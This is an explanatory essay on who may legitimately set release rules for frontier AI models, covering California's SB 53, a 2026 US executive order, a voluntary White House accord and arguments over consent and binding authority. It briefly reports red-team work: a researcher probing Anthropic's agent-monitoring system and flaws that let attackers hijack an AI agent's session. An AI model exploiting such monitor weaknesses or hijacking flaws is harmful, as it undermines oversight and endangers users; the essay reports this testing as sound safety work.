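# Who may legitimately set the release rules for AI systems: company consent and public authority

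## Release decisions and who makes them today

Release rules determine whether a company may release a powerful AI model, when, to whom and on what conditions. In late 2026, no single body makes these rules. AI companies write some of them, governments negotiate others, legislatures have passed a few, and in the United States the executive branch has also intervened directly.

The rules mostly concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Because that standard changes as the technology advances, it is hard to use in a law, so California's legislature chose a threshold that companies can measure. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also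 directs a state department to reconsider the definition every year from 2027.

Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. SB 53 defines "deploy" in almost the same way, except that it excludes giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model.

### The forms of release

The forms of release differ mainly in who holds the model's weights. Weights are the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models published with all their code and data. Four situations matter most for release rules.

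A company can use a model heavily within its own organisation without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment. Much of the internal use is for building the next model. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Internal versions also tend to have fewer restrictions. Developers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or start training runs.

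A company can also share a model with chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, Anthropic set that limit itself, and the White House objected when the company proposed extending access to 120 organisations. Also in April, OpenAI offered a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, far more widely, to thousands of vetted defenders.

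With general access, customers use the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. The weights stay on servers the company controls. With published weights, anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. One model may pass through several of these stages. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, while the Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 immediately and published the weights eleven days later.

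A company can reverse every one of these steps except the last. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer hosting a model can monitor or limit its use, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model altogether. Withdrawal stops further use but does not undo what has already happened. A partner who has found a flaw with the model still knows about it, and code that an internal model wrote stays in the company's systems.

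A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Hosting sites can remove the model, which deters casual users, but motivated people can still find copies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes publication as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. A mistaken decision to wait is therefore easier to correct than a mistaken decision to publish.

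But waiting also delays the benefits of open weights. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights let independent researchers check a developer's claims, let people adapt models to neglected languages, and reduce dependence on a handful of firms. Publication also doesn't let everyone run a model immediately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3.

### Why rules attach at release

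Regulators borrowed the idea of checking AI systems before release from consumer products. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and put medical devices through trials. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, explains that this works because the main danger is to the person who uses the product. METR considers the approach sensible for AI too if most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption. Kwon and Casper find that AI law also follows product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that harm comes after the sale, so the company's duties begin at market entry.

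Release also opens a model to outside scrutiny. Users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists write about it. A model used only internally gets no such scrutiny, and a regulator may not know that it exists.

Release was also a convenient point to regulate, because developers were already testing models and publishing documents about them at launch. California's legislature built on that practice. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and it may include them in the document it would have published anyway. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is also tied to release. Developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive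 Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks release is the wrong moment to assess AI models. In an email published in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she argued that companies have very strong commercial reasons to launch fast, so anything required before a launch could easily be rushed. This applies to government approval as much as to a company's own tests. She added that an unreleased model may still leak to an adversary or be misused by someone inside the company. She proposes assessing the most capable models within each company on a regular schedule, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a launch is near.

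Her point about haste is a prediction from incentives, and she words it as a possibility. The point about unreleased models has more evidence. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have often not applied safeguards to their internal models. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) used METR's data to compare the models that most Anthropic employees could use with those open to the public between late February and late September 2026, and found the internal ones more capable on average. A check that begins at public release would have reached those models late. The record on theft is more reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

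Checks inside a company that aren't tied to a launch are feasible. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Rein needed Anthropic's permission to do this, however. California's law already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This falls well short of what Toner has in mind, because the company writes the summary, and Kwon and Casper note that the state receives none of the underlying test data and cannot independently verify the summary.

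Toner's proposal fits hosted models better than published weights. If a quarterly assessment reveals a danger in a hosted model, the company can withdraw the model, but it cannot withdraw weights it published six weeks earlier. Moonshot took only eleven days from announcement to publication. Some check before publication therefore looks hard to avoid, even for someone who accepts the rest of her argument.

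Other writers would keep a checkpoint but change when it applies. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), a LessWrong post by annawang, proposes that a company register each new version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The company would have less reason to rush the tests because it would gain nothing by finishing early, though it would have strong reason to lobby for a shorter wait. Brinton would instead let companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. Release would then matter more than it does now, because a company would have to pass any pre-release checks before using its own best model for that research.

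### Five kinds of rule-maker

Five kinds of body now make release rules, or something close to them.

- The company itself. Since September 2023 developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them; METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with one.
- A company and a government, by voluntary agreement. In May 2026 several developers agreed to give early access to their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests models by consent, as the consulting firm EY reported. Six companies signed a broader White House accord in September.
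- A government, by an order to a single company. In June 2026 US officials imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline, with no general rule on releases behind the decision.
- A legislature, by a statute with an agency behind it. SB 53 is one example, with civil penalties for violations, and the European Union's AI Act is another.
- A private standards body. Organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical standards that nobody has to follow until a law or a contract refers to them. SB 53 goes part of the way: large developers must describe how they incorporate international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

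These categories overlap. The executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government early access but does not require it, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the text expressly disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing. Four months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a de facto licensing system, and the administration had still not published the framework. Companies also make rules while petitioning the government for them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation alongside steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

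### Binding, rightful and wise

The central question is which of these bodies, if any, has the right to set release rules for a company that has not agreed to them. Political theorists call this right legitimacy. It is separate from whether a rule is binding, which depends on whether the company can set it aside merely by changing its mind, and from whether the rule is wise, which depends on what happens when people follow it.

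Suppose a company called Larch has trained a model that finds software flaws faster than programmers can repair them. Larch promises on its website to let the makers of widely used software work with the model for 90 days before anyone else gets it. The promise is wise because it gives those makers time for repairs, and few people would deny that Larch may hold back its own product. But the promise doesn't bind Larch, and when a rival launches something similar in the third week, Larch deletes the page and opens the model to everyone.

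Suppose instead that Larch made no promise, and that an official calls the firm that runs Larch's servers and threatens to cancel the firm's government contracts unless it keeps the model offline for those 90 days. The rule is still wise, since it gives the programmers the same time for repairs, and it binds Larch, which has no way out. But the official had no right to make it, because no law gave the official this power.

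Suppose that an elected legislature, after open debate and within its constitutional powers, restricts the model to domestic companies. The law binds Larch, and on most accounts of democratic authority the legislature was entitled to pass it. But it is a bad law, because volunteers abroad maintain much of the software those companies run and can no longer use the model to check their own code.

People arguing about actual releases often move from one of these questions to another. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that regulation should never come from industry, because a referee has to be separate from the players. This is a claim about who has the right to decide, and evidence that a company's tests are excellent would not answer it. Toner's objection to checks before release is about whether they are wise, and it would apply no matter who ran them. Stan (2026) points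 out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges in the September accord remain voluntary, which is a point about whether they are binding. Congress could make them binding by turning them into law, but the audits might still be poor.

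## The argument that rules needing a company's consent are not governance

The companies that signed the September accord can drop its pledges whenever they like. Several writers argue that rules of this kind are not governance. Their argument, which none of them states formally, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To govern a party is to be able to bind it when it would rather not comply.
2. A rule that applies only while a party agrees to it leaves the decision with that party.
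3. Voluntary release rules apply to a company only while the company agrees to them.
4. Therefore voluntary release rules do not govern the company.

When the decision stays with the company, nobody else can hold it to the rule once it wants something different. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to dispute a premise.

### Who makes the argument

The fullest version of this argument is in The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, an essay about Anthropic's revision of its safety framework in February 2026. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until the necessary safeguards were in place. The revision replaced that promise with roadmaps, regular risk reports and commitments that depend more on what rival companies do. *The Voluntary Brake* objects that nobody outside the company had what it calls final authority, meaning the power to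 set and enforce limits when a company has strong reasons to continue. It concludes that "consent is not authority". It also suggests practical tests of a commitment, including whether it changes who can stop a release and who bears the consequences if the company ignores it.

Freese (2026), in *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism*, reaches the same conclusion by listing the roles that one company holds. The developer sets the danger threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, bears the cost of stopping and decides what happens next. Freese accepts that this may work well while the safe choice is also the profitable one. On this view, a safety mechanism exists only when someone outside the company can impose the safe outcome even if the company would prefer a different one.

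Critics make the same argument about the September accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

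One can accept the argument without supporting government control. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a safety regime that depends on who is chief executive is not a safety regime, but that a federal review staffed from the intelligence agencies and open to industry influence would be no better.

These writers think voluntary commitments can do some good, even if they do not amount to governance. Freese would much rather have them than not. The AI Monitor's essay says they set expectations and give employees something to cite when their leaders drift from them. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford calls them a better starting point than people might think, but says stronger measures will soon have to follow.

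### The consent of the governed

"Consent" refers to something different in this argument than in the American Declaration of Independence, which says that governments derive "their just powers from the consent of the governed". Most democracies honour that principle, and the argument can sound like an attack on it. If consent makes government rightful, it seems odd to hold a company's consent against a rule.

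John Locke gave the classic account in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that people are naturally free and equal, and that nobody can come under another's political power without consent. People give this consent when they agree to form a community. From then on the majority decides, because a single body can move only one way, and every member has to accept the result, including those who voted against it. He added that the original agreement would mean nothing if it left every member as free as before.

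Few people sign such an agreement. According to Harvard's *Consenting Adults*, Locke answered that anyone who chooses to live in a society tacitly consents to obey the tax laws its majority passes. Philosophers still dispute whether living somewhere amounts to consent, but even if it does, it is consent to membership and not to each law. Locke allowed a person who had consented only tacitly to give up their land and leave, but he allowed no one to keep their land and choose which laws to obey.

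If a rule needs a company's consent, that company alone can veto the rule meant to restrain it, and can escape the rule without leaving the jurisdiction. A developer covered by California's SB 53 has no such veto. The law applies to the developer even if its managers lobbied against the law and its employees voted against the legislators who passed it.

So the argument applies to company consent, not to public consent. A decision to release a model also affects people who had no part in the agreement, such as the customers of a bank whose software has a flaw that the model can find. Pointing out that the companies are "the governed" and have consented therefore doesn't answer the argument.

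CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) includes a description of the September accord as "almost like a constitution". On Locke's account, the comparison fails in an essential respect, because a constitution binds even people who would have voted against it and the accord does not bind even the companies that signed it.

### Three ways a rule can depend on consent

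The phrase "needs the company's consent" is ambiguous. For example, Larch, the invented company whose model finds software flaws, could agree to a 90-day delay in several ways.

- **Consent to enter.** Larch signs a contract with the makers of widely used software, promising them 90 days alone with the model. It was free not to sign. After signing, it must wait or pay them damages.
- **Consent that Larch can withdraw at will.** Larch posts the promise on its website and can delete it on any afternoon.
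- **Consent to each decision.** Larch agrees in principle that a government laboratory may test its models, but chooses each time whether to hand one over and whether to wait for the results.

Most voluntary release rules in the United States are of the last two kinds. A company can rewrite a safety framework that no law requires, and a signatory can abandon the September accord. Government testing under the June executive order depends on consent to each decision, because a developer chooses model by model whether to take part. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* distinguishes voluntary review, which lets a government and a company exchange information and spot risks, from both showing compliance with the law and answering to an independent self-regulatory scheme.

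The premise that the decision stays with the company is true of the website promise and the model-by-model testing, but not of the contract. Larch could choose whether to accept the 90-day rule only until it signed.

### Agreements that begin in consent and still bind

Contract law draws almost the same line as the argument does. If someone promises to do a thing only if they still feel like it, lawyers call the promise illusory, and courts will not enforce it because the person has given nothing up. An ordinary contract also begins in free agreement, but a party who later regrets it has to perform or pay. (Paying is often an option, so a contract does not guarantee that Larch will wait.)

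The history of arbitration shows how much the power to withdraw matters. In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private person settle their dispute. For centuries, English and American courts let either side cancel the arbitrator's authority at any time before the decision, so a party that saw the case going badly could withdraw. In 1925 the US Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes written arbitration agreements in commercial contracts irrevocable except on grounds that would undo any contract. The parties still choose whether to sign, but a party that expects to lose can no longer stop the process.

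Trade treaties went through a similar change. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the country that had lost. In 1995 the new World Trade Organization reversed the rule, so that a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. States now consented once, when they joined, instead of to each ruling. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case, so a losing country can now stall a ruling by appealing it.

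Arms-control treaties are weaker still, because states usually keep a right to leave. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw on three months' notice if it states that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The treaty legally bound North Korea while it was a member, but North Korea used its right to leave when it wanted something the treaty forbade.

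Sports leagues bind their members with very little help from the state. Clubs in English football's Premier League agree to limits on their financial losses. In November 2023 an independent commission found that Everton had exceeded these limits and deducted ten points, which an appeal board later cut to six. Everton protested but still lost points. In theory it could have left the league, but it would then have had no opponents worth playing.

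AI developers have no comparable reason to stay in a voluntary body. Most of the major ones belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates their work on managing risk. According to an article in Lawfare, the forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, and Elon Musk's company xAI does not belong to it. A developer that left the forum could still sell its model to the same customers.

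These cases refute the argument in its broadest form. Rules that initially require consent can still govern, provided that leaving is impossible, slow or very damaging. The cases also show that the rule-maker need not be a state, though contracts and arbitration ultimately rely on courts. But rules that require consent bind only those who agree to them, and the developer with the most to gain from an early release has the most reason to refuse.

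### Whether the rules are really voluntary

The premise about voluntary release rules is true almost by definition, but fewer rules fit the definition than their names suggest.

Some company rules that began as voluntary are now partly law. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that California's SB 53 and parts of the European Union's AI Act require frontier developers to publish risk frameworks, and that New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each company still writes its own and may revise it if it gives reasons. California can therefore penalise a company for ignoring its own rule but has little power over how strict that rule is.

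Other rules are voluntary on paper, but the company cannot safely refuse them. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. A developer that depends on federal contracts or export permissions may agree to a "voluntary" test because it fears what officials could do if it refused. The rule then binds the company, so the argument about consent does not apply. The objection to such a rule is that officials may have had no right to impose it.

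The word "voluntary" is a poor guide to how free a company is to leave an agreement. Two companies can sign the same voluntary agreement even though one is free to leave and the other would lose its largest customer by leaving.

### Whether governing requires the power to bind

Defenders of private rule-making are most likely to reject the remaining premise, that governing means being able to bind others. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball defines governing as the intellectual task of setting rules for how people should use systems and resources. On this definition, a standards body governs when it publishes a method for testing models, even if nobody has to use it. Ball also denies that governing requires absolute control, and counts families, insurers and financial markets among the private bodies that govern. He prefers such bodies for AI at present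 partly because they cannot imprison anyone and so can experiment more safely than a state.

Ordinary speech gives him some support. People say that a club's rules govern its chess games, even though either player may leave. The broad definition also covers the work of deciding what counts as a dangerous capability, which has to be done before anyone can enforce a limit on it and may be the hardest part.

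But Ball says that governing entails not only writing rules but also having ways to enforce them, settle disputes about them and hold people to account for disobeying them. He also wants the government to oversee the private bodies. By his description of governing, a release rule without enforcement is at best incomplete governance. Ball and the critics of voluntary rules disagree less than their definitions suggest.

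Ball's broad definition of governance includes voluntary rules, but it does not answer the critics' objection that such rules give nobody the power to stop a release that a company is determined to make. A reader commenting on the Hyperdimensional essay raised a version of this objection, predicting that companies would either opt out of private governance or choose the laxest body available in order to look safe.

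### When a company complies

Whether a rule is binding and whether a company follows it are separate matters. A company may keep a promise it could break, and it may break a law and pay the fine. A simple inequality shows what compliance depends on. Suppose that a company must choose between waiting, as a rule requires, and releasing its model early. Let

- g be what it gains by releasing early,
- r be what it loses in reputation by breaking the rule,
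- p be the chance that it suffers a legal penalty, and
- s be the size of that penalty.

A company that cares only about these amounts will wait when

g < r + p × s.

Suppose, for illustration, that Larch would gain $100 million by releasing early and lose $40 million from damage to its reputation. If a law also sets a $200 million penalty, and Larch has an even chance of having to pay it, breaking the rule costs Larch $40 million + 0.5 × $200 million = $140 million on average. That exceeds the gain, so Larch waits. Without the legal penalty, it would lose only $40 million, so it would release early.

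Now suppose that a rival launches a similar model. Larch loses customers to the rival every week it waits, so its gain from immediate release rises to 150, which is more than the expected cost of 140. To hold Larch to the rule, the authorities would have to raise the penalty or raise the chance of a penalty above 0.55, for example by hiring more investigators.

Reputation alone can be enough in other circumstances. If Larch sells mainly to hospitals, which chose it for its caution, it might lose 120 by breaking its word. It would then wait even without a law, as long as its gain stayed at 100.

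| Larch's situation | g | r | p × s | Total cost of breaking the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal penalty of 200, chance 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 140 | Waits |
| No legal penalty | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 | Releases |
| Rival has launched, chance 0.5 | 150 | 40 | 100 | 140 | Releases |
| Rival has launched, chance 0.6 | 150 | 40 | 120 | 160 | Waits |
| Cautious customers, no legal penalty | 100 | 120 | 0 | 120 | Waits |
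| Cautious customers, no penalty, rival has launched | 150 | 120 | 0 | 120 | Releases |

Some voluntary rules hold because breaking them brings no gain. A manufacturer that ignores the Wi-Fi standard makes phones that cannot connect, so nobody needs to force it to comply. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue from the success of standards in earlier digital technologies that voluntary consensus standards are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI. That success is encouraging for standards that make products work together, but it is weaker evidence for voluntary rules that delay a release, because waiting while others launch does not in itself give a company a better product.

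Abandoning even a purely voluntary promise can carry some legal risk. A reader's comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter says that a company that does so looks untrustworthy to employees and regulators, and may face claims that it advertised deceptively, if it used the promise to sell a product, or misled shareholders, if it is listed. The comment adds that large organisations find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist.

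General law applies whether or not the company has promised anything. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout argues that the threat of liability every day deters companies from building dangerous products, because investors will not fund a product that is likely to bring ruinous lawsuits. So p × s in the inequality can be above zero without any AI statute, though it may be too small to prevent an early release. If Larch faced a one-in-five chance of losing 200 in court, its total cost of early release would be 80, and it would still release. If the chance were 0.35, the total would be 110 and it would wait.

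Fear of future legislation also pushes companies to keep their promises. Law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, writes that companies adopt voluntary governance partly to stave off state intervention. A company that expects a broken promise to lead to a strict law risks more than its reputation. But this pressure lasts only while the threat is credible, and Duball reports that President Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

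The model leaves out moral motives. Larch's managers may wait because they think it right, and its engineers may refuse to work on a launch they consider reckless. Such motives can be counted as part of r, but r then becomes hard for outsiders to observe. The inequality also treats a penalty as a price the company can choose to pay, whereas under some laws a court can order the company to stop and punish its officers if they carry on.

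The sources of pressure also differ in who controls them. A legislature that sees gains rising can increase the penalty, but nobody can increase the harm to Larch's reputation in the same way. A rival's launch may well reduce what Larch stands to lose, because angry customers can no longer move to a competitor that waited.

### The version that survives

A narrower argument is that a rule a company can drop at will, with little consequence, fails when compliance is most burdensome to the company. This argument avoids the objections based on the contracts, the leagues and Ball's definition because it excludes rules that begin in consent and then become binding, and it does not depend on what "govern" means.

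A company has most reason to withdraw a revocable promise when it would gain a lot from early release, which is also when the promise is most needed. When the gain is small, the company keeps its promise, but it would probably have waited anyway. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how a company that pauses loses ground to competitors that do not, and how the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the commercial stakes. The Future of Life Institute found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

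A rule "fails" here if nobody can rely on it, even if the company sometimes follows it. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026 although no law required it to, and the software makers who benefited could not have known beforehand that it would. Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, says voluntary governance "fails unpredictably", protecting people while relations are good and leaving them exposed when they are not. The unpredictability is itself harmful, because a team that expects 90 days for repairs will schedule the work differently from one that may get three weeks.

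The narrower argument matters more because, with frontier models, the rules that are costly for a company to follow are often the ones that protect the public from serious danger. Larch's model is valuable to both security firms and thieves because it is good at finding flaws, so a more capable version raises both the gain from release and the harm from releasing too soon. This link weakens once a rival has published an equally capable model, because attackers may already have what they need and Larch's waiting protects fewer people. Anthropic gave a related reason for revising its framework, arguing that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may be less safe. The AI Monitor takes this seriously but replies that it shows the arrangement is weak, because the promise now depends on what the least careful competitor does.

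None of this shows that an outside authority would make better decisions. The AI Monitor concedes that regulators may not yet have the technical competence to hold full power to stop a release, and that weak oversight can produce safety only on paper. It also observes that an outside authority need not approve releases in advance. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a federal agency can investigate defects and compel recalls. However, a recall would not retrieve model weights that had already been published.

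The remedy does not have to be a statute either. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the September accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. Larch could supply some enforcement itself by placing 120 million dollars with an independent trustee, who would pay it to the software makers if Larch released the model early. The total cost of breaking its promise would rise from 40 million dollars to 160 million, enough to outweigh the gain of 150 million after the rival's launch. Larch would have consented to this as freely as it consented to the page on its website, but in the third week, with customers leaving for the rival, it could no longer withdraw its consent without losing the deposit.

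## How voluntary commitments on release work and whether they are kept

American AI companies have made promises to their government since 2023, but nothing like Larch's deposit backs them. Since 2024, these promises have included agreements to let a federal laboratory test new models.

### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI the following year. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026 that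 also provide for evaluations before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

In practice the developer gives a model to the government's testers, who probe it and report what they find, and the developer then decides what to fix and when to launch. Neither announcement mentions any power to delay a release.

Testing on these terms can still make products safer. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But a quick repair that protects paying customers requires little sacrifice from a company, so the episode is weak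 evidence of what OpenAI would do if a finding called for a two-month delay.

The agreements also depend on trust in the testers. CAISI now has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff now answer informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence. A developer that came to doubt that the testing was technical rather than political could stop sending models.

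### The June order and the unpublished framework

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second route for review, with a four-step procedure.

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, consults other officials and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies.
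3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get early access.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply. The period comes before release to trusted partners, although press reports often say it comes before public release. The threshold covers only cyber skills, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

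The order does not tell officials what to do if they find a danger. It says its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but this limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' authority under other laws, and in the same month officials used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported in early July, citing the Financial Times, that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use advanced models in the United States and abroad. An earlier draft of the order had a much longer review period.

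Officials finished the framework on schedule, a White House official told Semafor, and briefed companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner listed the basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may share a model with foreign governments.

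The government can easily defend keeping its benchmarks secret, because publishing them would let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold and would show hostile states what American officials fear most. Those risks are a poor reason to withhold the procedure, such as how long testers keep a model, who sees the results and what officials ask for when a model worries them. As Semafor noted, companies that were not briefed have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they cannot read. The public is worse off than those companies, because it cannot check whether a company has followed a rule that only the company and the government have seen.

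The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions where the stakes of AI are high. By that standard, too little has been published about the framework to show that it makes any release safer or delays one.

### The September accord

The accord of 29 September 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came from the industry. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated the draft, according to reports that Stan (2026) collects in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia helped win over the other executives before a lunch at the White House. The document has fewer than 400 words (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026).

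Each company that signed undertook to do four things, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

- operate strong internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking other systems;
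- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended;
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

None of the four sets a condition for releasing a model. Each company also designs its own controls, while the auditor assesses whether those controls operate as intended. An auditor could therefore report, quite truthfully, that a feeble control was working exactly as its designers had planned. (Whether an auditor whom the company hires and pays is independent is a separate problem.)

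President Trump signed alongside the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Microsoft's missing signature is odder than Amazon's, since Microsoft had agreed to CAISI testing only four months earlier.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase CBS News put in its headline. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him at greater length, pointing to the importance of the people who had signed and calling the document "a form of protection". The most natural reading of "morally binding" is that a company that breaks its promise deserves blame but faces no penalty, and the text provides for none. Elon Musk said the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework". The French lawyer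 Eric Barbry, quoted in New Vision, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, though he also thought that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when calls for regulation are growing.

Signing the accord may have changed little. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. They also report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch, when the accord was not yet in place. A company's restraint after September is therefore hard to attribute to the accord.

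Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to monitor it. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, its leaders and the companies agreed on the accord's first official deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan lists the dates from the White House's statement.

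| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

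These dates are an improvement, because an outsider will be able to ask in January whether Meta has an auditor and expect a yes or no. However, they are deadlines for setting up oversight. The list doesn't say when an auditor must finish, and it contains no promise to publish the findings or to hold back a model during an audit, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a new model whenever it liked.

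### The Paris Call

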